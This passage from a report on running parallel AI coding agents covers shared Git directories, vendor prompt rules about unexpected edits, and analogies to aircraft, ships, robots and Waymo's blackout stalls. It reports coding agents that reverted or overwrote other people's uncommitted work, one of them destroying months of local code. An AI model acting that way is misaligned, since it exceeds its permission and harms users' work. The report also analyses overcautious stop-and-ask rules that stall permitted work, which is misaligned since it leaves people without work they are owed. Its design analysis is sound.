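Both companies eventually gave agents their own copies of the repository. *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) measured a problem this avoids. A Git working directory has a single index, the list of changes that will go into the next commit. The command "git add" puts a file on the list, and "git commit" normally saves everything on it. If agents A and B share a directory and each add a file, the first to commit can save both files.

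Mikhalev tested this with two scripts that started at the same instant. Each repeatedly created a new file in its own folder, then added and committed it, retrying up to ten times if Git reported a lock.

| In one shared directory | No pause, 400 attempts | 200 ms pause before commit, 400 attempts | No pause, 2,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other writer's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
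| Attempts where the other writer had already committed the file | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Files missing from every commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each writer had its own worktree, none of these problems occurred and every attempt produced a commit. In the shared directory, a 0.2-second pause was enough to put the wrong file in every commit. The writers never touched the same file or folder, so telling agents to keep to their own files wouldn't have helped.

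The scripts committed almost constantly, so these rates are much higher than a pair of real agents would produce. But an agent that adds a file, thinks, and then commits leaves a gap of several seconds. An agent that has to share a directory can reduce the risk by naming its own files in the commit command, because Git then leaves out everything else on the list.

### Fleets compared with a single agent

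Cursor and Anthropic sell the tools and models demonstrated in these projects, and neither reported a controlled comparison with a single agent. Their reports of failures are probably more reliable than their reports of successes, since they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran a smaller, controlled test in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They asked agents to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents in the same directory. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by roughly 1 to 5 points and made runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

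Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but often for reasons unrelated to dividing the work. On one task, the agents had to recreate a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and with subagents it passed 77%. A single agent given a short instruction to examine the original thoroughly first passed 75%. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 percentage points.

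Teams did better in longer runs. On three hard tasks with up to 20 hours of agent time, teams eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. Lyu, Yin and Zhang attribute part of this to fresh context, because a single agent with a long history kept making small edits that achieved little. Running a single agent in a series of new sessions also sped up its early progress, without risking conflicting edits.

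## Instructions given to coding agents: ignore, work around or stop and ask

Coding agents that share a folder will eventually find changes they didn't make. Developers often decide in advance how an agent should respond and put the rule in its system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request, or in a file such as AGENTS.md, which agents read when they start work on a project. These rules show what developers want agents to do, which may differ from what agents actually do because a model can overlook or misapply an instruction.

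### The Codex prompt, clause by clause

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a complete prompt for Codex, the company's coding agent. Several clauses deal with changes the agent didn't make.

| Situation | Instruction to the agent | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in unrelated files | Ignore them | Proceed |
| Changes in files the agent touched recently | Read them carefully and work with them | Proceed after re-reading |
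| Any existing changes by someone else | Never revert them unless the user asks | A limit on proceeding |
| Unexpected changes noticed during the work | "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask the user what to do | Escalate |
| A destructive command, such as `git reset --hard` | Never run it unless the user requested or approved it | Escalate |

Elsewhere in the prompt, OpenAI tells the agent to have a "bias to action", make reasonable assumptions, and not end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked".

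These clauses conflict in ordinary situations. Suppose agent A is editing main.py when someone changes the README, which is unrelated to A's task. Under the first clause A should ignore the change, but under the fourth it should stop. If the change is in main.py, which A edited five minutes ago, the clauses require A both to work with the change and to stop. The bias to action favors continuing in either case.

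Timing is probably the best way to reconcile the clauses. A user might edit files between Codex's turns, and the agent can ignore those changes or work with them. The stop rule would then apply only to changes that appear during a turn. But an agent can tell the difference only if it looked at the files when the turn began. If it first checks 20 minutes into the turn, it doesn't know how long the changes have been there.

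"Unrelated" is also hard to judge. In the earlier example of the renamed function, A had no plans to edit utils.py, so it might consider that file unrelated and ignore the change that breaks its program. To be safe, an agent should treat a file as related if its own work depends on anything in it.

### When another agent made the change

OpenAI's stated reason for never reverting existing changes is that the user made them. That is a fair guess when one person works with one agent, but it is often wrong when several agents share a folder. Git doesn't show who made an uncommitted change, because it records an author only when someone commits. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the Codex app's review pane shows Codex's changes alongside the user's and any other uncommitted changes in the repository.

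The rule against reverting is still sound if another agent made the change, since that agent's work should be protected too. Working with the change is riskier than working with a user's edit, which usually reflects what the user wants, because another agent's edit may be half finished or mistaken. SWE-Touch showed that agents often keep a faulty edit even after being told about it.

The stop rule has bigger problems. Users can immediately explain a change they made themselves, but if an agent made it, they have to find out which one and why. Agents also save files much more often than people do. Suppose five agents share a folder and all follow the rule strictly. One saves a harmless edit, and the other four notice it, stop and ask. The user now has four questions to answer and only one agent still working. If that agent then notices an earlier edit by one of the others, it stops too, and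 no agent works until the user replies.

The rule covers only "unexpected" changes, though, and an agent that knows about the others has less reason to be surprised. OpenAI instructs Codex's main agent to tell the helper agents it starts, called "workers", that they aren't alone in the codebase. Workers were originally also told to ignore other agents' edits. OpenAI revised this in a change titled *feat: better multi-agent prompt*, so that workers must not revert others' edits and should adjust their own work to accommodate them. The main agent must also make each worker responsible for particular files or modules.

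The revised instruction handles the renamed function better, because a worker that ignored the new name would keep calling the old one, but it still depends on the worker noticing the change. *You are the Root Agent* is a prompt in a copy of the Codex repository and may never have been part of a release. It warns that helper agents can become confused if things change while they are idle, so it tells the main agent to send them updates when it changes its plan.

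### OpenAI's later versions of the stop rule

OpenAI relaxed the rule in the Codex prompt for its next model, GPT-5.4. Under the new version, the agent should assume that unexpected changes probably came from the user or an automatic tool. It should stop and ask only if the changes directly conflict with its current task, and otherwise carry on. OpenAI kept the bans on reverting others' changes and on running destructive commands without approval.

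The strict rule remained in the prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a copy of a Codex release on the site Tech Dev Notes still contained it in August 2026. Two Codex agents in one folder may therefore follow different rules if they run different models. This could occasionally help, since one would stop while the other continued, but it is not something to rely on.

The relaxed rule removes the contradiction over unrelated files and probably prevents most unnecessary stops, but the agent now has to judge what counts as a direct conflict. Two agents rewriting the same function is an obvious case. If a helper is renamed in another file, the agent will recognize the conflict only if it connects the rename with the call it is writing. The new wording doesn't mention other agents as a possible source of changes.

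OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide suggests telling the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks. It also suggests having the model finish all the preparation before it asks for approval, so that the user can approve a concrete result just before a final step such as publishing a website.

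OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests four reasons for stopping to ask:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- The agent is blocked.
- The user has to make a decision.
- The next action is destructive or irreversible.

OpenAI offers these as starting prompts for developers' own applications. Another agent's edit isn't one of the four listed reasons to stop, so it justifies stopping only if it leads to one of them. This is close to the theory section's conclusion that asking is worthwhile mainly when a mistake would do serious damage.

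Both guides also encourage agents to resolve merge conflicts without asking. Git keeps the earlier commits, so a bad resolution can be reversed, but only if someone notices it. Lin found that Cursor's workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Resolving a conflict is therefore riskier than creating a separate worktree, though the guides put both in the same category.

### OpenClaw's rule: assume that others are working

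OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people use through messaging apps. Its instructions for coding agents apply even when an agent hasn't noticed anyone else working. In a change titled *docs(agents): forbid git stash without consent*, from when the project was called Clawdis, the instructions were to assume that others might be working, leave unrelated unfinished work alone, and avoid "cross-cutting state changes", which affect everyone using the folder.

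Two more changes, *docs(agents): require consent for worktrees* and *AGENTS.md: split local and safety notes*, made the rule more specific.

| Command | What it can do to other agents in the folder | When an agent may use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `git stash` | Removes their uncommitted edits from the files and stores them elsewhere | Only on request |
| Switching branches | Changes the files they are using and sends their next commits to the wrong branch | Only on request |
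| Creating, changing or removing a worktree | Can delete a folder that another agent is using | Only on request |
| `git pull --rebase` | Brings in new commits from the shared repository | When the user says "push", without discarding others' work |
| `git commit` | Can include their unfinished edits | For the agent's own changes, unless the user says "commit all" |

At first, agents needed a request from "Peter", evidently the project's founder, Peter Steinberger. The later version accepts any explicit request.

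This rule has two advantages over a stop rule. An agent can follow it without knowing whether anyone else is there, so it can serve as a default. It also works when every agent follows it, because the agents only have to avoid disturbing one another and don't need to decide who goes first.

The rule protects unrelated work but doesn't cover what to do when two agents need to change the same function. An agent can also get stuck when pushing. If others have added commits to the shared repository, it has to pull them before it can push, and Git normally refuses `git pull --rebase` while any tracked file has uncommitted changes, including another agent's. The `--autostash` option avoids this by temporarily setting the changes aside, but OpenClaw specifically forbids it, so the agent has to wait for the others to commit, or ask.

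Separate worktrees would avoid this, and other projects prefer them. *docs(agents): clarify branch lifecycle and worktree workflow*, from ZeroClaw, another open-source agent project, requires one worktree for each active branch. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lets agents create worktrees on their own initiative. OpenClaw's restriction makes sense if its owner wants to run several agents in one folder and track where their work is, but it gives up the isolation that performed best in Geng and Neubig's experiments.

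A sample AGENTS.md file in *Towards self-improvement*, by the coding company Software Mansion, briefly tells agents that they may be running in parallel with others and should cooperate and avoid committing others' changes. This makes agents aware of one another but leaves them to work out how to cooperate.

### Claude Code: investigate first

*Executing Actions with Care*, a section of Claude Code's prompt as reproduced on an unofficial site, instructs the agent to investigate unfamiliar files, branches or settings before deleting or overwriting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. The agent should normally resolve merge conflicts rather than discard changes. If it is still in doubt about a risky action, it should ask.

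The prompt applies the same approach to lock files, which some programs create while they are changing shared data. An agent that finds one should check which process holds it before deleting it. Git leaves a lock file behind if a command crashes, and every later command that needs the lock then fails. Deleting the file is the right fix in that case, but if the command is still running, deleting it could let two commands change the same data at once. On a single machine, the agent can usually find out in seconds whether the command is still running.

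Investigating won't always reveal who made an edit, though. Claude Code's agent teams also have a shared task list, so a team member that finds an unfamiliar file can check whether someone's task explains it. Separate Claude Code sessions in the same folder don't necessarily have such a list.

### Refusing to write to a changed file

Some editing tools protect each file with optimistic concurrency control, which doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. When the agent reads a file, the tool records the file's state, such as the time of its last change or a hash of its contents. When the agent tries to write, the tool compares the current state with the recorded one. If they differ, it rejects the write and tells the agent to read the file again.

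Other tools compare only the lines around an edit. Codex's `apply_patch`, for instance, takes the lines to remove and add, and some unchanged lines that show where the edit goes. The edit can succeed even if another part of the file has changed, as long as the tool still finds the lines it needs.

Suppose a file contains a function `total` that calls another function, `price`. Agent A reads the file and starts improving `total`. Agent B then changes `price` to return cents instead of dollars. A check for changes anywhere in the file blocks A's edit, so A has to read the file again and may notice the new unit. A check for changes only in the surrounding lines finds `total` unchanged and accepts the edit, and the totals may come out 100 times too large. The stricter check also blocks A if B only corrected a spelling mistake, but re-reading one file takes little time.

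Even the stricter check misses changes in other files the agent has read, such as the renamed function. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 20 files, checking only the file it writes to would miss about nine in ten cases where something it read has changed.

The check has other gaps. A shell command can change a file without going through the editing tool. Another agent may write between the comparison and the save, unless the tool prevents that. And after a refusal, an agent can read the new version and still overwrite it, because the check only ensures that the agent has read the current contents. The agent itself has to understand what changed.

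### What users report

Users have reported agents behaving differently from the written rules. *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says that Codex "cleaned up" by restoring any file someone else had changed while it was working. In *Agent trying to do git diff/git status at the end of each task*, a Cursor user described a similar problem with GPT-5.2, which checked for changes after each task, mistook edits by the user or another agent for accidents, and tried to revert them, even in unrelated parts of the project. Someone replying for Cursor said the team hadn't seen this before.

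In the Cursor case, the agent looked for changes, but it apparently assumed that it was working alone, so it treated every unfamiliar edit as its own mistake. An agent that re-reads to check for changes also needs to know that others may have made them.

Commands that affect the whole folder can do damage even when an agent runs them only to look at something. Victor (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in a Shared Working Tree*, describes five agents sharing a repository in March 2026. One ran `git checkout` to inspect earlier work, and the other four lost work in progress. OpenClaw's ban on switching branches might have prevented this.

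In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reported that Codex had replaced local code with an old version from the repository. The user had no backup and had relied on a setting that was supposed to make Codex ask before unsafe actions. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, a sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace, while an approval policy controls when it must ask. The sandbox protects files outside the workspace, but the unfinished work of the user and other agents is usually inside it.

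These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because people post when something goes wrong and nobody counts the uneventful sessions. The posts also give too little detail to establish what instructions each agent had. They do suggest that it is unwise to rely on the prompt alone to protect irreplaceable work. Regular commits and separate worktrees help even when the agent ignores its instructions. In Du and colleagues' experiment, agents likewise did better when software enforced their rules than when they only had the text.

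### With someone to ask and with nobody

The best argument for stopping is that an unexplained change may be the agent's only evidence that someone else is working in the workspace. What the agent has read may be out of date, and the user may know something that isn't in the files. When the user is at the keyboard and only one agent is running, a question might take a minute. If the agent continues, it could waste an hour of work or build more code on top of a mistake.

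However, most changes in a busy workspace have nothing to do with the agent's task, so questions about them are false alarms. Adding agents increases both the number of these changes and the number of agents asking about them. The next section describes what happens when one person receives too many requests for help. A user who gets dozens of pointless questions may start approving everything without reading it, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

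The case for continuing is strongest when nobody is there to answer. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour run in the evening, notices an unexpected edit after an hour, and stops. It loses seven hours. If a conflict would take 30 minutes to repair, continuing would be better even if a conflict were certain. In its GPT-5.3-Codex guide, OpenAI similarly recommends more autonomy or a "non-interactive" mode for automated tests of the model, but notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

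An agent has more reason to ask first if continuing could destroy something irreplaceable, but it can keep working while it waits. It can leave the disputed file alone, record its question for the morning, and work on another part of the task. With a suitable tool, GPT-6.2 can send the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This gets most of the benefit of asking without the long wait, provided the agent has other work to do and doesn't treat the lack of a reply as permission.

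Whoever starts an unattended run should therefore decide beforehand which actions have to wait. Neither a bare instruction to "stop and ask" nor turning off all approval prompts makes that distinction. It seems reasonable to let the agent re-read, adapt and continue on its own branch when it is editing ordinary files under Git. Deleting a database or discarding someone's uncommitted work can wait until a person is available to approve it.

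## Vehicles and robots without signals or contact

Regulators and designers have to decide in advance what a vehicle should do when it loses contact, because it can't always stop and wait for an answer as a coding agent can. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a car that stops in an intersection blocks everyone behind it. Aviation and shipping have relied on lost-contact rules for decades.

### When an aircraft loses its radio

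Pilots flying in cloud can't see other aircraft. They fly under instrument flight rules (IFR), and air traffic controllers keep them apart by radioing each one a route and an altitude. If the radio fails, US pilots follow a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.185. The full text is in *IFR operations* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

A pilot who loses contact in clear weather, or reaches clear weather later, continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the regulation specifies three things.

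1. **Route.** The pilot flies the route in the last clearance, which is the controller's permission to proceed. If the controller was steering the aircraft by radar, the pilot goes directly to the point or route the controller had named. A pilot with no assigned route flies the one the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan.
2. **Altitude.** On each segment of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and the one the controller said to expect.
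3. **Timing.** A clearance extends to a certain point. If an approach to landing begins there, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the time at which the controller said to expect further clearance. If the controller gave no such time, the pilot uses the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. If no approach begins there, the pilot leaves at the expected time, or immediately if there is none, and flies to a point where one does.

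Suppose a controller assigned 7,000 feet and said to expect 9,000 feet from the second segment onwards.

| Segment | Assigned | Minimum | Expected | Altitude flown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7,000 | 5,000 | none | 7,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The controller has the same clearance, flight plan and minimum altitudes as the pilot, so can work out where the silent aircraft will go and move others out of its way. In *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots that controllers will provide service on the assumption that the pilot is following the regulation. Pilots and controllers learned the rule before they needed it, as with the traffic light in Halpern and Moses's example.

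The prediction can still be wrong, because a pilot may deviate from the rule in an emergency. The FAA's manual, which the flight school Angle of Attack reproduces in *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, states that it is "virtually impossible" to write procedures for every kind of radio failure. Pilots have to use their judgment in situations that the regulation doesn't cover.

An aircraft following this default proceeds, and depends on someone else being able to yield. If the controller's transmitter failed instead, every aircraft would continue on its last clearance and nobody could move one out of another's way.

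### Two aircraft on a collision course

Large aircraft carry a last-resort collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which doesn't depend on air traffic controllers. According to FAA slides, it repeats its calculations once a second. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, and works out each aircraft's distance and altitude from the replies. If a collision seems likely, it advises the pilot to climb or descend. It never recommends a turn, according to Angle of Attack's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS I & II)*.

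Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their collision avoidance systems have to choose opposite maneuvers. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first to choose sends its choice over a data link and the other takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice. Priority rules like this one break ties between identical agents.

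If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, the system chooses a direction by itself and keeps tracking the other aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that version 7.1 of the software can reverse its advice if the other pilot sees the danger and moves the same way. It can also do so when both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot flies against the advice. The previous version sometimes failed to reverse when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. An aircraft without a working transponder doesn't show up on TCAS.

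Two sources of coordination can be worse than one if they disagree. In July 2002, the onboard collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed a passenger jet over Überlingen in southern Germany to climb and a cargo jet to descend. A controller who didn't know this had told the passenger jet to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Pilots are now instructed to follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller.

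### Give way or hold course

Navigation rules prevent ties by giving two vessels different duties. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its right must give way. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. OpenJurist's *Conduct of vessels in sight of one another* and CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* give the US versions of the two rules, which apply in stages.

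| Situation | Give-way vessel | Stand-on vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vessels risk colliding | Must take early and substantial action to keep well clear | Must hold course and speed |
| The give-way vessel clearly isn't acting properly | Still has to keep clear | May maneuver to avoid a collision |
| The give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone | Still has to keep clear | Must do whatever best helps to avoid one |

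The stand-on vessel has a duty to hold its course and speed because the give-way captain plans a turn around where that vessel will be. A stand-on captain who slowed down out of courtesy could end up in the path of a give-way vessel trying to pass behind.

The middle stage works like a timeout, and it creates a new risk, because the give-way vessel may finally act just as the stand-on vessel stops waiting. A clause in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reduces this risk. If circumstances allow, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts at this stage in a crossing shouldn't turn left for a vessel on its left. The give-way vessel will usually turn right to pass behind, so a left turn by the stand-on vessel would put the two at risk of collision again.

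The rule sets no distances or times, so it can cover both tugs and supertankers. Experienced captains can judge when the other vessel is failing to act, but a programmer would have to specify a distance or time for an agent.

These duties apply only when the vessels can see each other, since holding course does little good if the other captain can't see it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation Rules* cover restricted visibility, such as fog, in a separate rule, Rule 19. Under that rule, neither vessel has the right of way, and both must go at a safe speed and be ready to maneuver.

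### Robots that each make half the correction

Small robots in a warehouse meet too often for anyone to plan each encounter. *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) introduced ORCA, a method for robots to avoid each other when they exchange no messages and none has the right of way. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and sizes of its neighbors and recalculates its own velocity many times a second.

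Suppose robots A and B have velocities v_A and v_B and will collide within some chosen time if they continue. Let u be the smallest change to their relative velocity, v_A − v_B, that would prevent this, and let n be a direction of length 1 pointing out of the set of relative velocities that lead to a collision. A may choose any new velocity v for which

(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0.

A makes at least half of the necessary change in velocity, and B makes at least the other half in the opposite direction. If A has several neighbors, each one adds a similar condition, and A picks the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that meets all of these conditions.

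For example, suppose A and B are 10 meters apart and heading towards each other at 1 meter per second each, so they will meet in five seconds. Their centers need to stay 1 meter apart, but on their present courses they will pass at only 0.4 meters. They have to gain 0.6 meters of sideways distance in five seconds, or 0.12 meters per second. Each robot therefore moves aside at 0.06 meters per second. They agree on which side to pass because both calculate the same smallest change from the same positions. (If they were exactly head-on, left and right would be equally good, and they would need another way to break the tie.)

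The method assumes that the other robot follows the same rule. If B doesn't react to A, A's first correction adds only 0.3 meters and leaves the centers 0.7 meters apart, which is a collision. A recalculates constantly and each time adds half of the distance still missing, so it can usually get clear if it has enough time. It may not if it detects B late or if B swerves to the same side. A robot can make the whole correction itself if it has a way to detect that the other won't react.

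### Robots that jam and robots that freeze

Each ORCA robot heads for its own goal, so several can block one another in a doorway. Dergachev and Yakovlev (2021) studied such deadlocks in *Distributed Multi-Agent Navigation*. They added software that detected when a group of robots seemed stuck and planned joint moves for just that group, which might include some robots backing away from the door. In certain simulated cases, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99%.

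Those were the most favorable cases, and plain ORCA is usually enough in open space. The approach still seems sensible, because the robots coordinate only where the default has failed. The check matters as much as the planning, since robots that are all yielding to one another may look the same as robots with nowhere to go.

Robots moving among people have a different problem, which *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 meters wide. The robot can locate each person to within 0.3 meters on either side, and this margin grows by 0.3 meters for every second it predicts ahead.

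- After one second, the two people could be anywhere in a combined width of 2.4 meters, which leaves the robot a gap.
- After three seconds, the combined width is 4.8 meters, which is more than the corridor. The robot finds no safe path and stops, although the people would have made room.

Trautman and Krause argued that reducing uncertainty wouldn't solve this problem, because people cooperate to avoid collisions and a robot that predicts each person separately ignores that cooperation. Even with perfect predictions, the robot might treat the corridor as blocked by two people because it didn't expect them to step aside. Their planner instead predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, so it could consider paths where everyone gives way a little.

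In tests on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the planner did about as well as the real pedestrians or better. Reducing the uncertainty in a planner's separate predictions still left it far too cautious.

Recorded pedestrians can't react to a robot, so this was weak evidence that people would make room for one. A study with Ma and Murray (2015) tested a real robot in 488 runs through dense crowds. At densities close to 0.8 people per square meter, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

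A robot can reasonably expect people to make room, because they nearly always do. But two robots that each expected the other to step aside would face the go-or-wait game again.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets.

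According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars by default treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car that is unsure may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and it then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants give advice, which the car can reject, and don't drive the car.

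In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gave most of the times.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | The first lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking cars or sending them back |
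| Sunday afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that delayed answers to the cars' requests had added to the congestion. The congestion may in turn have led to more requests, since a crowded intersection is harder for a car to judge.

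Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the state's definition as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had to move two. (It also mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure evidently counts stops.)

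Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, or four to five for every long stop. The rate of long stops at dark lights must have been lower than that ratio suggests because, according to the filing, some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic. It also isn't always possible, according to the filing, to tell whether a car needed help, so these numbers don't show how often the default failed.

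Stanford CIS, a law school center on internet policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were also stuck behind other robotaxis, so remote assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. In that case, answering requests in order of arrival would waste time, because giving a car permission to go is useless until the car ahead of it has moved.

Waymo's line for first responders was also backed up, and KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests caused both the delays on this line and the slow answers to cars. A separate emergency line doesn't help much if the same event overloads both channels.

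### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo decided mainly to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests to staff. It said it had set up these requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. Staff also get an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't give numbers.

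Waymo was slow to release details. At a state hearing in January, it claimed that the number of stops was confidential. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company for this, and Waymo published the number at the end of the month.

In April, California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilized vehicles. The announcement doesn't mention a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer from its own company, and those waits were the original problem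 in San Francisco.

The changes for blackouts don't cover every emergency. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

The same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for the opposite mistake, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view.

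It seems that the car stopped treating the instruction as binding when it could no longer see the officer. A pilot who loses contact keeps to the last clearance. That would have been the better default here, at least for a while, because an officer who wants a car to stay put may not signal continuously. But the car also needs a rule for when the instruction expires, so that it doesn't obey it indefinitely. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

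### Two hundred vehicles and twenty responders

Waymo has said that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Seven driverless-vehicle companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their vehicles request it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The following example therefore uses invented numbers.

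Suppose 200 vehicles each ask a question after every ten minutes of driving, and each answer takes a responder two minutes. While all the vehicles are moving, they ask

200 ÷ 10 = 20 questions a minute.

That is 20 × 2 = 40 minutes of work every minute, so the company needs forty responders. If it has only twenty, they answer ten questions a minute, and at first the backlog grows by ten a minute.

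The backlog eventually levels off because stopped vehicles send no new questions. When n vehicles are stopped, the others send (200 − n)/10 questions a minute. This equals the ten answers a minute when n = 100, so half the fleet ends up stopped at any given time, with each vehicle waiting ten minutes after every ten minutes of driving.

| Responders | Answers per minute | Vehicles stopped at any time | Length of each stop |
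| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 15 | 50 | 3.3 minutes |
| 40 | 16.7 | 33 | 2 minutes |

These figures are for questions that arrive at even intervals. Real questions come in bursts, so stops would be somewhat longer. On a road, stopped vehicles would also hold up vehicles that had no question.

The shortage would be hard to predict. Suppose each vehicle normally asks for help once every 100 minutes. The fleet then sends two questions a minute, which keeps four responders busy, so a company with twenty seems to have five times as many as it needs. But a blackout affects every vehicle at once. If each one then asks ten times as often, the company needs forty responders and is twenty short within minutes.

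Halving the time each answer takes would help as much as doubling the staff. But the best remedy is to answer the shared question once, as Waymo does with its blackout marker. If a supervisor can tell every vehicle that the lights in an area are out and the four-way rule applies, each vehicle needs to ask only about intersections that are unusual in some other way. If this removes nine questions in ten, four responders are enough again.

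A company also needs a default action for vehicles that get no answer in time. Neither staying put nor driving on is very safe in the middle of an intersection. When Waymo suspended its service, it told the cars to pull over and park, which kept them from blocking others while they waited. A car could do this by itself after a minute or two without an answer, if it had somewhere to pull over.

### What carries over to software

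The queue calculation applies to coding agents because one surprising event can make all of them ask at once. If someone upgrades a library that 50 agents depend on, a rule to stop and ask could lead them to send 50 versions of the same question. A person should be able to answer it once in a place that every agent reads, and an alert for sudden increases in questions would show when this is needed.

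A coding agent that keeps a file locked while it waits for an answer blocks others, like a car stopped in an intersection. The agent can get out of the way much more easily than the car, by saving its work on a branch and releasing the lock.

The radio-failure rule for pilots applies only partly to agents in a repository. An agent that loses contact with its planner could finish the last task it received, using only the files named in that task. Pilots can rely on their last clearance because a controller is keeping other aircraft out of the way. But after a long silence from an agent, the planner may have given its files to another agent. It is therefore safer for the agent to finish the work on its own branch and wait to merge until it is back in contact.

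The maritime rule assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. Agents in separate worktrees are more like ships in fog, since neither can tell whether the other is giving way. If someone assigned the roles beforehand, one agent could still proceed while the other yielded, but an agent couldn't step in when the other failed to act, because it wouldn't find out until the merge.

ORCA is the least useful for LLM agents. Robots can each make half of a correction because a small sideways movement is useful by itself, and they can adjust it a fraction of a second later. But renaming a function in only half the places it is used breaks the program, and an LLM agent may think for minutes before it looks at the files again.

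The biggest difference between software agents and vehicles is that software agents can often undo their work, while a car collision may kill someone. Copying a robotaxi's caution for ordinary edits under version control would therefore be a mistake.

Even when its next step is irreversible, an agent usually has an easier choice than the cars in San Francisco did, because postponing a deletion seldom harms anyone, while a car waiting at an intersection where the traffic lights are out is a hazard.
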